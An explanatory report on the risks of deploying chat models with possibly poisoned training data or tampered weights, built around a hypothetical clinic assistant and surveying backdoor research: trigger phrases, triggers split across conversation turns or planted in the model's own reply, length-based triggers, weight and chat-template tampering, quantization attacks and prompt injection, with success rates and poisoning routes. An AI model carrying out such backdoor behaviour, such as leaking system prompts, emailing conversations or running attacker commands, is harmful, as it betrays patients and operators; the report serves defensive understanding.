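# Deploying chat models whose training data may be compromised: risks to users and operators, third-party models, and governance

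## How a chat model is built and where it can be compromised

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model that has been trained further to hold a conversation. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly. A chat model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little, rather than from rules that someone wrote. Anyone who can influence the training examples, or edit the weights afterwards, can therefore influence the finished model's answers. A model is compromised if someone has altered its behaviour in either of these ways, or through the files that accompany the weights, without the knowledge of the organisation that deploys it.

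Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a particular condition, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a deliberately tiny example. A small model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the researchers add a short phrase to the question and change the answer to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still corrects mistaken users, except when the phrase is present. Its ordinary answers do not reveal the phrase, so a tester who does not know it can only guess.

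### A clinic's assistant, stage by stage

A hypothetical clinic wants an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about medicines, test preparation and appointments. It can't afford to train a model from scratch and would rather not send patients' messages to an outside company, so it looks for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. It finds a medical conversation model with many downloads on a model hub, a website where people publish models and datasets (Hugging Face is the largest).

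Three parties produced that file. A developer trained the original model, a small firm (a third-party fine-tuner) adapted it to medical questions, and a volunteer compressed the result and uploaded it again. The clinic is the operator, meaning the organisation that puts the model into a service, and its patients are the end users.

| Stage | Who controls it | What the clinic can see |
|---|---|---|
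| Pretraining | The developer, and in part whoever writes the web pages it collects | At most a general description of the data |
| Fine-tuning | The third-party fine-tuner and its data suppliers | The firm's description, sometimes the dataset |
| Preference training | The fine-tuner and the people who rate answers | Usually nothing about individual ratings |
| Compression and re-upload | The volunteer | The file, the uploader's name, the download count |
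| Chat template | Whoever last packaged the file | The template's full text, if somebody opens it |
| Deployment with tools | The clinic, and whoever writes the documents the model reads | Its own settings, documents and conversation logs |

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text gathered mostly from the web, and each error shifts the weights slightly. This produces what Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls a "base" model, which can continue text but has not been trained for conversation. Pretraining uses too much text for people to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens. It adds that in most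 cases no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model, because a dataset is often a list of links to pages on other people's servers. An attacker may therefore need only to control a page that the developer collects, without access to the developer's computers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The medical firm uses patients' questions paired with good answers, and it wrote some of these pairs and downloaded others. Any poisoned pairs in the downloaded data would shape the weights too, and a dishonest firm could add its own. Preference training follows, in which people mark the better of two answers. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. They often collect the comparisons from many people, which Vassilev and colleagues count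 as another route for poisoning.

An attacker who has the finished weights can add a backdoor without tampering with the training data. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied backdoors made by small edits to a model's weights after training, across 18 models of 14 designs. The clinic could therefore confirm that the training data was clean and still not know whether someone had altered the model file afterwards.

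Developers typically release weights at full precision, which need expensive hardware to run. Volunteers then make smaller versions by quantization, which stores each weight in perhaps 4 or 8 bits instead of 32. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the most common format for such models, in roughly 180,000 repositories. The volunteer could swap in altered weights. Vassilev and colleagues also report that an attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision and turns harmful once somebody quantizes it. Test results that the fine-tuner published for its own uncompressed version therefore do not establish that the file the clinic runs is safe, even if the volunteer is honest.

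The same file usually contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. A chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the template marks where each speaker begins and ends. The marks vary by model, and Hugging Face notes that formats can differ even between two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The template runs every time the model produces a reply. Fogel and colleagues showed in eighteen models that an altered template can add hidden instructions when a trigger appears, without any change to the weights or training data. Unlike the weights, a template is readable text, but people who download models generally assume it only handles formatting, and the hub does not independently check that it matches the original.

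The clinic controls the last stage. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and connects the model to a searchable store of patient leaflets and to the appointment calendar. Because the model is connected to the calendar, a bad output can cancel an appointment as well as give a patient a bad answer. The clinic can inspect everything it adds, though it may not have written all the leaflets.

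### The whole conversation is the input

At each turn the template assembles the full transcript again, so a chat model answers the whole conversation so far and not just the latest message. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, put this in symbols. If a patient's first three messages are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the model's first two replies are y₁ and y₂, then the input at the third turn is

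h₃ = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃).

A trigger can sit anywhere in that sequence, and it can be a phrase or a topic. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) demonstrated that it can also be the length of the input, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026), in its survey of earlier attacks, lists triggers made of fragments scattered over several messages. A clinic that tests its assistant with a thousand single questions tests only first turns, so it would miss a trigger that is spread over several messages.

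### Attack success and false triggers

Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. The false-trigger rate is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, on which it does the same.

Suppose an attacker wants the clinic's assistant to recommend a particular online pharmacy, and a researcher who knows the trigger tests the model. The assistant recommends the pharmacy in 188 of 200 triggered conversations, an attack success rate of 94%. It also recommends the pharmacy in 10 of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a false-trigger rate of 0.2%.

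In service, the 0.2% false-trigger rate can account for most of the bad answers. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger. Of 100,000 conversations, 10 would then be triggered, and about 9 of those would go wrong. About 200 of the 99,990 ordinary conversations would also go wrong. Stray recommendations would outnumber the intended ones by roughly twenty to one, and they are the clinic's best chance of noticing the problem, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden needs a very low false-trigger rate. The clinic would struggle to measure either rate, because it would need to know the trigger to measure the attack success rate, and which behaviour to count to measure the false-trigger rate.

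Published figures are similar in size to the invented ones. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored models on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones per configuration. The attack success rate exceeded 94% in every configuration, and the false activation rate was 0.3% or lower for triggers of two or more words. However, the false activation rate depends on the queries, so it may differ for patients' messages to a clinic, which are unlike general-purpose test queries.

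An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a clean model sometimes gives harmful answers too. Hao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, to give harmful answers after a certain combination of topics. They tested two combinations, with 100 triggered conversations for each. The backdoored models gave the intended answers in 94% and 93% of conversations, compared with 12% and 3% for a version trained without poisoned data. The backdoor therefore raised the rate by about 82 and 90 percentage points.

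Neither rate measures the model's ordinary performance, so researchers report that too. An attack that ruined ordinary answers would be noticed, so a stealthy backdoor leaves them intact. In the capital-cities example, accuracy on untriggered questions stays at about 88%.

### Five problems that people confuse

Suppose a triggered backdoor makes the clinic's assistant tell a patient to take twice the correct dose of a medicine. The error appears only under the attacker's condition, so the assistant gives the right dose to everyone else, and to the same patient on another day. Repeating the question without the rest of the conversation may also produce a correct answer.

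Poisoning can also work without a trigger. ScienceAlert describes "topic steering", in which attackers fill the web with false claims so that a model trained on those pages repeats them to anyone who asks. Because no trigger hides these claims, a clinic could find one about a medicine by asking the model about that medicine, but only if someone thinks to ask. Standard medical tests can miss the problem. In an experiment reported by ScienceAlert, models trained on a little medical misinformation spread more harmful errors than clean models but scored as well on those tests.

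Harmful data can also enter by accident. The fine-tuner's data may have included an old leaflet with a dose that doctors have since halved, which can hurt a patient as badly as an error planted by an attacker. Accidental errors differ in how they are investigated and fixed, since no adversary is trying to hide them or interfere with cleaning the data or correcting the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their taxonomy because they arise without an attack.

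In the fourth possibility, the training and the weights are sound, but the assistant may have looked up the dose in a leaflet that someone had tampered with, or read a web page containing text addressed to the model, such as an order to disregard its earlier instructions. Planting such an order is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a document rather than from the user. It works because a language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single crafted document in a searchable store was enough to redirect a model's answers. The clinic can fix the problem by deleting the document, but the problem may well remain if the clinic only replaces the model. Replacing the model would remove a backdoor in the weights, while deleting the document would not. The two problems can also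 occur together, since a retrieved document can bring a backdoor's trigger into a conversation in which the patient typed nothing unusual.

Some model file formats can run code when a program opens them, so a model file can carry malicious code. The code attacks the clinic's computer as soon as a technician loads the file, before the model has answered anybody, and would not normally show up as a wrong dose. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, treats "malicious pickling", which exploits one such format, as a risk separate from data poisoning. Security firms have found files with malicious code on public hubs and also call them "backdoors", in the older sense of a hidden way into a machine. A scan for dangerous code can catch these files but still pass a model with poisoned weights, because weights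 are only numbers. An altered chat template falls between these categories because it is a program but does harm through the text it feeds to the model, and can do so without breaking into the computer.

### Why users and operators depend on people they never meet

A patient using a chat window with her clinic's name on it cannot tell which model produced the answer or who trained it. Even if she could download the weights, she would learn nothing from them, so she relies on the clinic to have chosen the model well.

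The clinic has more access to the model but not much more insight into it. A programmer can read the source code of ordinary open software to look for sabotage, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the same way. The clinic can test the model, but tests won't activate a backdoor unless they include its trigger. Tanveer points out that organisations can also deploy an open-weight model without inspecting its behaviour at all. The clinic is left to rely on the model's reputation. Fogel and colleagues observe that people treat high download counts as an informal sign of safety, although a count shows only how many others chose the model, perhaps for the same reason.

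Honest suppliers could give the clinic assurances in good faith, but each knows only part of how the model was made. The volunteer knows only what he did to the file. The fine-tuner can vouch for the examples it wrote but has to trust the developer for the base model, and the developer trained that model on pages written by millions of strangers.

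## How poisoned data enter training, and how few are needed

Poisoned examples can enter a model's training data through strangers who post on the web, people who publish datasets, people paid to write fine-tuning examples, people who rate the model's answers, and the developer's own staff. An insider may control all of the data, but an outsider can usually reach only a tiny share of it, so the seriousness of the outside threat depends largely on how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

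### Routes into the training data

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already alter the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set at all. Their first method exploited datasets that consist of links to other people's servers, as many large image datasets do. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed name controls what later downloaders receive from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, a popular dataset of about 400 million images.

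Carlini and colleagues' second method targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that training datasets use. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is present when a snapshot is taken stays in the snapshot after they repair the live page. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot if nobody limited or blocked the edits. Carlini and colleagues did not poison any real dataset. They searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the lapsed-domain method and found none.

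Six of the ten datasets in the study now support integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. Researchers have also shifted their attention from a few well-known sources to ordinary web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining dataset. They instead studied public comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page.

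A comment has to pass several obstacles before a model trains on it. The page must accept comments, the software that extracts text from the page must keep them, and the page must then pass the developer's filters for spam, language and quality. Graf and colleagues measured each step on real crawled pages and multiplied the results:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Automated posting could reach that number.

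The estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced comments in saved copies of web pages. They never posted to a live site, where defences against bots might have stopped them. They also used only one open filtering process, and commercial developers may filter differently. The same method ruled out automated advertisements as a route into the training data, because the crawler never collects their text.

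Shared datasets, such as the one the clinic's fine-tuner downloaded, are a more direct route because whoever publishes one controls every example in it. Developers also hire contractors to write examples, and an attacker could get hired. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention this possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning the web. They also cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors by poisoning the preference ratings that people give to a model's answers. Those experiments show that bad ratings can do harm, but not how easily an outsider could submit enough of them.

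*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that studies of outside attackers usually poison 5% or less of the data, because a larger share might alert the developer. A malicious developer or fine-tuner does not need to hide the poison and could poison all of the data. A defence that works against a small share of poison may therefore fail against such an insider.

### Why 250 documents were enough

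Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger model, which makes larger models seem harder to poison. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic (the developer of Claude), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

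The study trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. Each combination was trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents added at random positions, and each of these versions was trained three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

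The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is easy to measure before a model can hold a conversation. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so

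250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens.

The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents' 420,000 tokens made up 0.00016% of them. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The largest model therefore trained on more than twenty times as much clean text for each poisoned document, but the extra text didn't protect it. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the largest model's data, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of this length.

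One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Another may be that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the response.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch (the group of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights). The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

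### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where datasets are far smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

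They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the English-to-German version, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results. If n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples, then

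attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k).

As k rises, the exponent 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Dataset size has much less influence. By this formula, increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula describes only one set of experiments, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

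A larger model may also be easier to poison with the same data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were harmful. The number and percentage of harmful examples were the same for every model, so neither could explain a difference between large and small ones. The researchers measured how much each model's score changed after fine-tuning.

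Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. Google's Gemma-2 series probably showed the opposite trend, though the study does not establish why. The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker for backdoors than for poisoning in general. Two of the three datasets had no trigger. One taught compliance with harmful requests, and the other taught hostility to a politician. The third taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and Bowen and colleagues call its evidence on size suggestive but inconclusive.

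### A harmful backdoor that survived clean training

A model connected to tools can do more harm than producing gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. An agent here is a model that carries out requests by issuing commands that other software executes.

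The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Each model then went through fine-tuning, preference training and practice on command-line tasks, all with clean data. They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own requests, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training.

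The attack on the largest model had a 92.7% success rate with the ordinary-text trigger, against 10.5% with the rare string. A test request counted as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. The researchers justify this measure by noting that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The lower figures in their appendix are the relevant ones for a single encounter.

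| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text: at least 1 of 32 tries | Ordinary text: single try | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest model issued the command about half the time with the ordinary-text trigger, but in fewer than one try in fifty with the rare string. The successes with the rare string were concentrated in a few requests. Only 10.5% of requests containing it produced at least one success in 32 tries, whereas about 44% would have if every try had had an independent 1.8% chance.

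Each figure is an average of three training runs, which differed a lot. In the middle-sized model, the single-try rate for ordinary text ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. The figures rise with model size in every column, but three sizes and three runs are weak evidence of what a much larger model would do.

Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never issued the command. After the later training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on requests without the trigger. They also did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so an operator who ran only those tests would not have noticed a problem.

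### Counts and percentages

The two results for how much poisoned data an attacker needs, 250 documents and 0.1%, differ partly because they use different units. The agent study's dataset was 100 billion tokens for every model, so 0.1% was also a fixed amount of text, about 100 million tokens. The study's poisoned documents were roughly 200 tokens each, so there were about 500,000 of them. That is 2,000 times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, and about 240 times as many poisoned tokens.

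Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts. With 250 documents, the success rate after all the training was 0.0% at every model size, even when they required only one success in 32 tries. The comparison with the gibberish result is imperfect, because these documents are shorter, and 250 of them hold only about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000. But 2,500 of them hold about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the gibberish experiment, and the success rate was still at most 1.4%. The harmful command was harder to plant than gibberish, at least in a form that lasted through later training.

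The smaller trials also don't show that a constant number of poisoned documents produces this behaviour. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 0.6% success in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on an amount of data suited to its size. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their percentage of the training data predicts that pattern. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the main experiment showed that results can vary a lot between runs.

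The two results are therefore compatible. The number of poisoned documents needed to teach a model a simple behaviour hardly changes as models and datasets grow, when the behaviour is measured soon after the model learns it. That number depends on the behaviour and on later training, so 250 is not a general threshold for compromising a model.

Percentages do matter for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much a model's performance on clean text falls as the poisoned share rises. In their own training runs, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

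Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. The exponent a tells how quickly the damage falls when there is less poison.

Standard theory suggests that a should be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. A model that has fully learned from clean data has reached the point where its error is lowest. A little poison moves it away from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and because the error is nearly flat there, it grows only with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so this explanation is incomplete.

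Halder and colleagues propose that rare, extreme examples carry much of what a model learns from real data. Limiting the influence of such examples therefore keeps out some poison but also loses useful information. In a simplified mathematical model that they solved exactly, q measures how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme. Damage is proportional to the poisoned share raised to an exponent, which is q/(q + 2) when the trained model and its dataset grow in step, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. If q is 4, these exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage about 5-fold in the first case and about 32-fold in the second.

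None of this contradicts the constant-number result, because the theory is about general quality and the experiments deliberately used more poison than a backdoor needs.

### Three objections

The 250-document attack arguably did nothing dangerous. The model wrote gibberish, which a user would notice at once, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that the backdoor lasts through realistic later training. The backdoor in the agent study was harmful and did last, but it needed far more poison. At the 0.13% inclusion rate estimated for web comments, placing 500,000 documents would take attempts on nearly 400 million pages. Nobody has yet shown how far the amount of poison needed for a harmful, lasting backdoor can be reduced.

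The models are also small by current standards. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which Carlini and colleagues cite, a model with 500 billion weights needs about 11 trillion training tokens, about 42 times the largest dataset in the 250-document experiment. Applying that result to the biggest commercial models is therefore an extrapolation. Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. The agent study and most of the fine-tuning results suggest that they are, but Graf and colleagues did not find this when they trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour one company over a rival. Poison at 0.1% of tokens moved the models' preferences by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

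The type of behaviour may explain the disagreement. A general preference for one company can show up in any conversation on the subject, so ordinary fine-tuning has more chances to change it than to change a backdoor, whose trigger seldom appears in clean examples. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would be a mistake to assume either that larger models are protected from poisoning or that they are always easier to poison.

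The third objection is that developers filter their data. Neither the 250-document experiment nor the agent study tested filtering, because the researchers put poison directly into prepared datasets. Graf and colleagues tested an open filtering process, and it removed about 94% of the pages with poisoned comments that had survived text extraction. But it removed pages with ordinary comments at nearly the same rate, which suggests that it was rejecting low-quality pages rather than detecting poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

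Filtering thus makes an attack harder and may stop the crudest kinds. Outsiders can't easily judge how much protection it gives at a particular company, since most commercial developers don't publish their filters. No study covered here followed poison from a live website, through a company's own filters, to a harmful act by a finished product.

### People who want to poison AI data

Attackers already have many of the tools needed to poison training data. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals routinely buy lapsed domains to exploit the trust that people and software still place in them, and propagandists have long used networks of automated accounts to spread misleading text. Those campaigns targeted human readers, but their text can also end up in a training set.

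In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose anonymous organisers ask website owners to feed deliberately faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. They want to make models worse in general rather than plant a backdoor. On the theory described above, general damage would probably take a larger share of the data. The project is good evidence that some people want to poison training data and are willing to organise to do it. To show that it had worked, someone would have to find the material in a training set and measure a change in a model trained on it.

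## Triggers spread over a conversation

Most of the backdoors described so far respond to something in a single request, such as a phrase. A chat model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so an attacker can also make a backdoor respond to a combination of ordinary-looking messages. For example, the clinic's assistant could answer questions about a blood test and a painkiller correctly when a tester asks them in separate conversations, but give a bad answer about the painkiller when a patient has already asked about the blood test.

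### How turns multiply the possible triggers

A model that answers single questions has one set of possible inputs, namely every question that somebody could ask. At the third turn of a chat, the possible inputs are all the combinations of a first message, a first reply, a second message, a second reply and a third message. Hao and colleagues write this as a product of sets:

D(h₃) = D(x₁) × D(y₁) × D(x₂) × D(y₂) × D(x₃)

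As before, each x is a user's message and each y is a reply. D(x₁) is the set of all possible first messages. The multiplication sign means that any member of one set can go with any member of the others. An attacker can split a trigger across several of the user's messages and make it depend on their order.

The number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can test. Suppose the clinic's tester has a list of 50 topics. Trying each topic alone takes 50 conversations, every ordered pair takes 50 × 49 = 2,450, and every ordered triple takes 117,600. Even then, the tester would be assuming that the trigger consists of topics and that those topics are on the list.

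Splitting a trigger across messages also makes it harder to notice. Hao and colleagues put both halves of a trigger into one message by joining a question about banking to one about robbery. The backdoor still worked in about 80% of tests, but the combined message read oddly. Its similarity to the robbery question alone was 0.63, where 1 means the two texts have the same meaning. Neither question has to change when they are sent in separate messages.

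### Two topics as a joint trigger

Hao and colleagues released their study in April 2024 and describe it as the first systematic analysis of backdoors in multi-turn chat. They trained Vicuna-7B and a smaller chat model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), to give harmful answers only after a conversation had covered two topics. In one version, both topics were criminal, and the model refused a question about the first crime but answered a harmful question about the second. In the other, an innocent conversation about banking came before a harmful question about robbery. The training data also contained conversations with only one criminal topic and a safe answer, which taught the models not to give harmful answers when only half of the trigger was present.

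To imitate a cautious operator, the researchers then fine-tuned each backdoored model on 20,000 clean examples meant to make it more helpful and less harmful. They call this step re-alignment.

| Model | Topics | Trained without poison | Backdoored | After re-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Two criminal | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama | Innocent, then criminal | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B | Two criminal | 12% | 94% | 72% |
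| Vicuna-7B | Innocent, then criminal | 3% | 93% | 71% |

The percentages are attack success rates, each from 100 triggered conversations. Without the full trigger, the backdoored Vicuna was hard to tell from a clean one. Its two versions scored 8.68 and 8.89 out of 10 on ordinary answers, against 8.96 for the clean model. The backdoored model refused 98% of general harmful questions, against 96% for the clean model, and 96% of harmful questions that touched only one trigger topic, against 94%, so an operator who checked only those refusals would have judged it slightly safer.

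Re-alignment worked much better on a simpler backdoor. It cut TinyLlama's attack success rate from 78% to 10% when the trigger was one criminal topic, but only from 76% to 65% when the trigger was two. This is probably because ordinary safety data contain many refusals on any one criminal topic, which directly contradict a single-topic backdoor, but seldom contain the attacker's particular pair of topics in the right order. More clean data helped only partly. In a test of 16 combinations of dataset sizes on TinyLlama, the rate stayed above 50% even when the re-alignment set was almost three times as large as the attacker's whole training set. It also stayed above 50% when the clean data came from a different source. Other backdoors respond differently to further training, so these figures do not show how well re-alignment works in general.

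Hao and colleagues tested only two models, both small and from the 2023 generation, with triggers on only two topics. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged the quality and safety of the answers, so any errors it made affect the results. With 100 conversations per test, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable, but they compared only two models, which differ in more than size.

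The backdoor also did harm only when someone asked for help with a crime, so an ordinary patient would never have encountered it. It would suit an attacker who wanted to misuse the clinic's assistant himself.

*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Attacks* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also examines triggers scattered over several turns. It proposes a defence that acts while the model is writing its reply, and reports that this reduced the backdoor to as low as 0.35%. That is the best case, but it suggests that defenders can counter at least some such triggers without finding them first.

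### A trigger in the model's own reply

Hao and colleagues include the model's replies in their formula but set them aside, assuming that an attacker cannot control them. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can get the model to produce the trigger itself. The attacker asks an innocent question whose natural answer contains the trigger word. Once the model has used the word, it complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. A filter that reads only users' messages cannot detect the trigger, because it appears only in the model's reply.

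The attack has two steps, and both must succeed. In the main tests, on four open-weight models, the word appeared in 22% to 65% of first replies. Once it had appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of the harmful requests. For one version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, the two rates were 60% and about 94%, so the whole attack worked in

0.60 × 0.94 ≈ 56%

of conversations. The same calculation gives 22% to 64% across all the tests. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the higher, second-step figure as the success rate of the whole attack, because better-chosen questions made the word appear almost every time. That is reasonable for an attacker who can choose his questions, but too high for a user who stumbles on the word.

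Such accidents would be uncommon but not negligible. In three large collections of conversations, the word appeared in one in 500 to one in 5,000 exchanges. In this experiment, an accident would have had no effect unless the user then asked a harmful question, but an attacker could attach some other behaviour to the word.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the Llama model. They prepared 100 pairs of conversations that differed in one word of the model's earlier reply, and measured an internal signal that tends to be stronger when a model is about to refuse. The signal was weaker with the trigger word in 95 of the 100 pairs. All the conversations had only two turns, so it is unknown whether the word would still work after a longer gap.

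### Long conversations that trigger themselves

A trigger can be the length of the input instead of particular words. A language model processes the tokens of its input in parallel, so it needs separate information about their positions to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This information also reflects the input's length. *MetaBackdoor*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, made length a trigger by pairing long, naturally worded inputs with the attacker's chosen output during training.

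They first tested the idea on simple tasks such as sorting news stories, where 90 poisoned examples gave the attack an average success rate of 91%. To find out what the model was responding to, they took stories too short to trigger the backdoor and changed only the tokens' position numbers. When they added the same amount to every number, the model still gave the attacker's answer for 24% of the stories, about as often as that answer was correct. Doubling the spacing between the numbers raised the rate to 82%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to how far apart the tokens seemed to be, which in normal use depends on the length of the text.

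The researchers then trained a model to reveal its system prompt whenever the input was long enough. The model copied out prompts it had not seen in training, including strings of random characters, so it had learned a general rule rather than memorising examples. The boundary was gradual. The model revealed the prompt in 15% of tests when the input was four tokens below the intended length, and in 100% when it was three tokens above.

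Length matters more in conversation, because every exchange makes the input longer. In another experiment, an ordinary user chatted with a backdoored model that had learned to write a command that emails the conversation to an attacker. The attack succeeded if the model wrote the command and the first 30 tokens of the email matched the real conversation.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Success rate |
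|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 75% |

Seven hundred tokens is roughly 500 English words, and a patient describing her symptoms could easily write that many without typing anything unusual. The attacker would not have to be present. But the 75% figure comes from only 24 successes in 32 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 87%. The model also only wrote the command; no email was sent, and a product that asks for confirmation before sending anything might have stopped it. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

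An attacker who cannot see the finished product will also find it hard to choose the trigger length, because the clinic's system prompt and any leaflets the assistant retrieves count towards the length of the input. If these are long, they could set off the backdoor in the first exchange, where the clinic's testers would probably notice it. If the attacker sets the trigger length very high to avoid this, few conversations will reach it.

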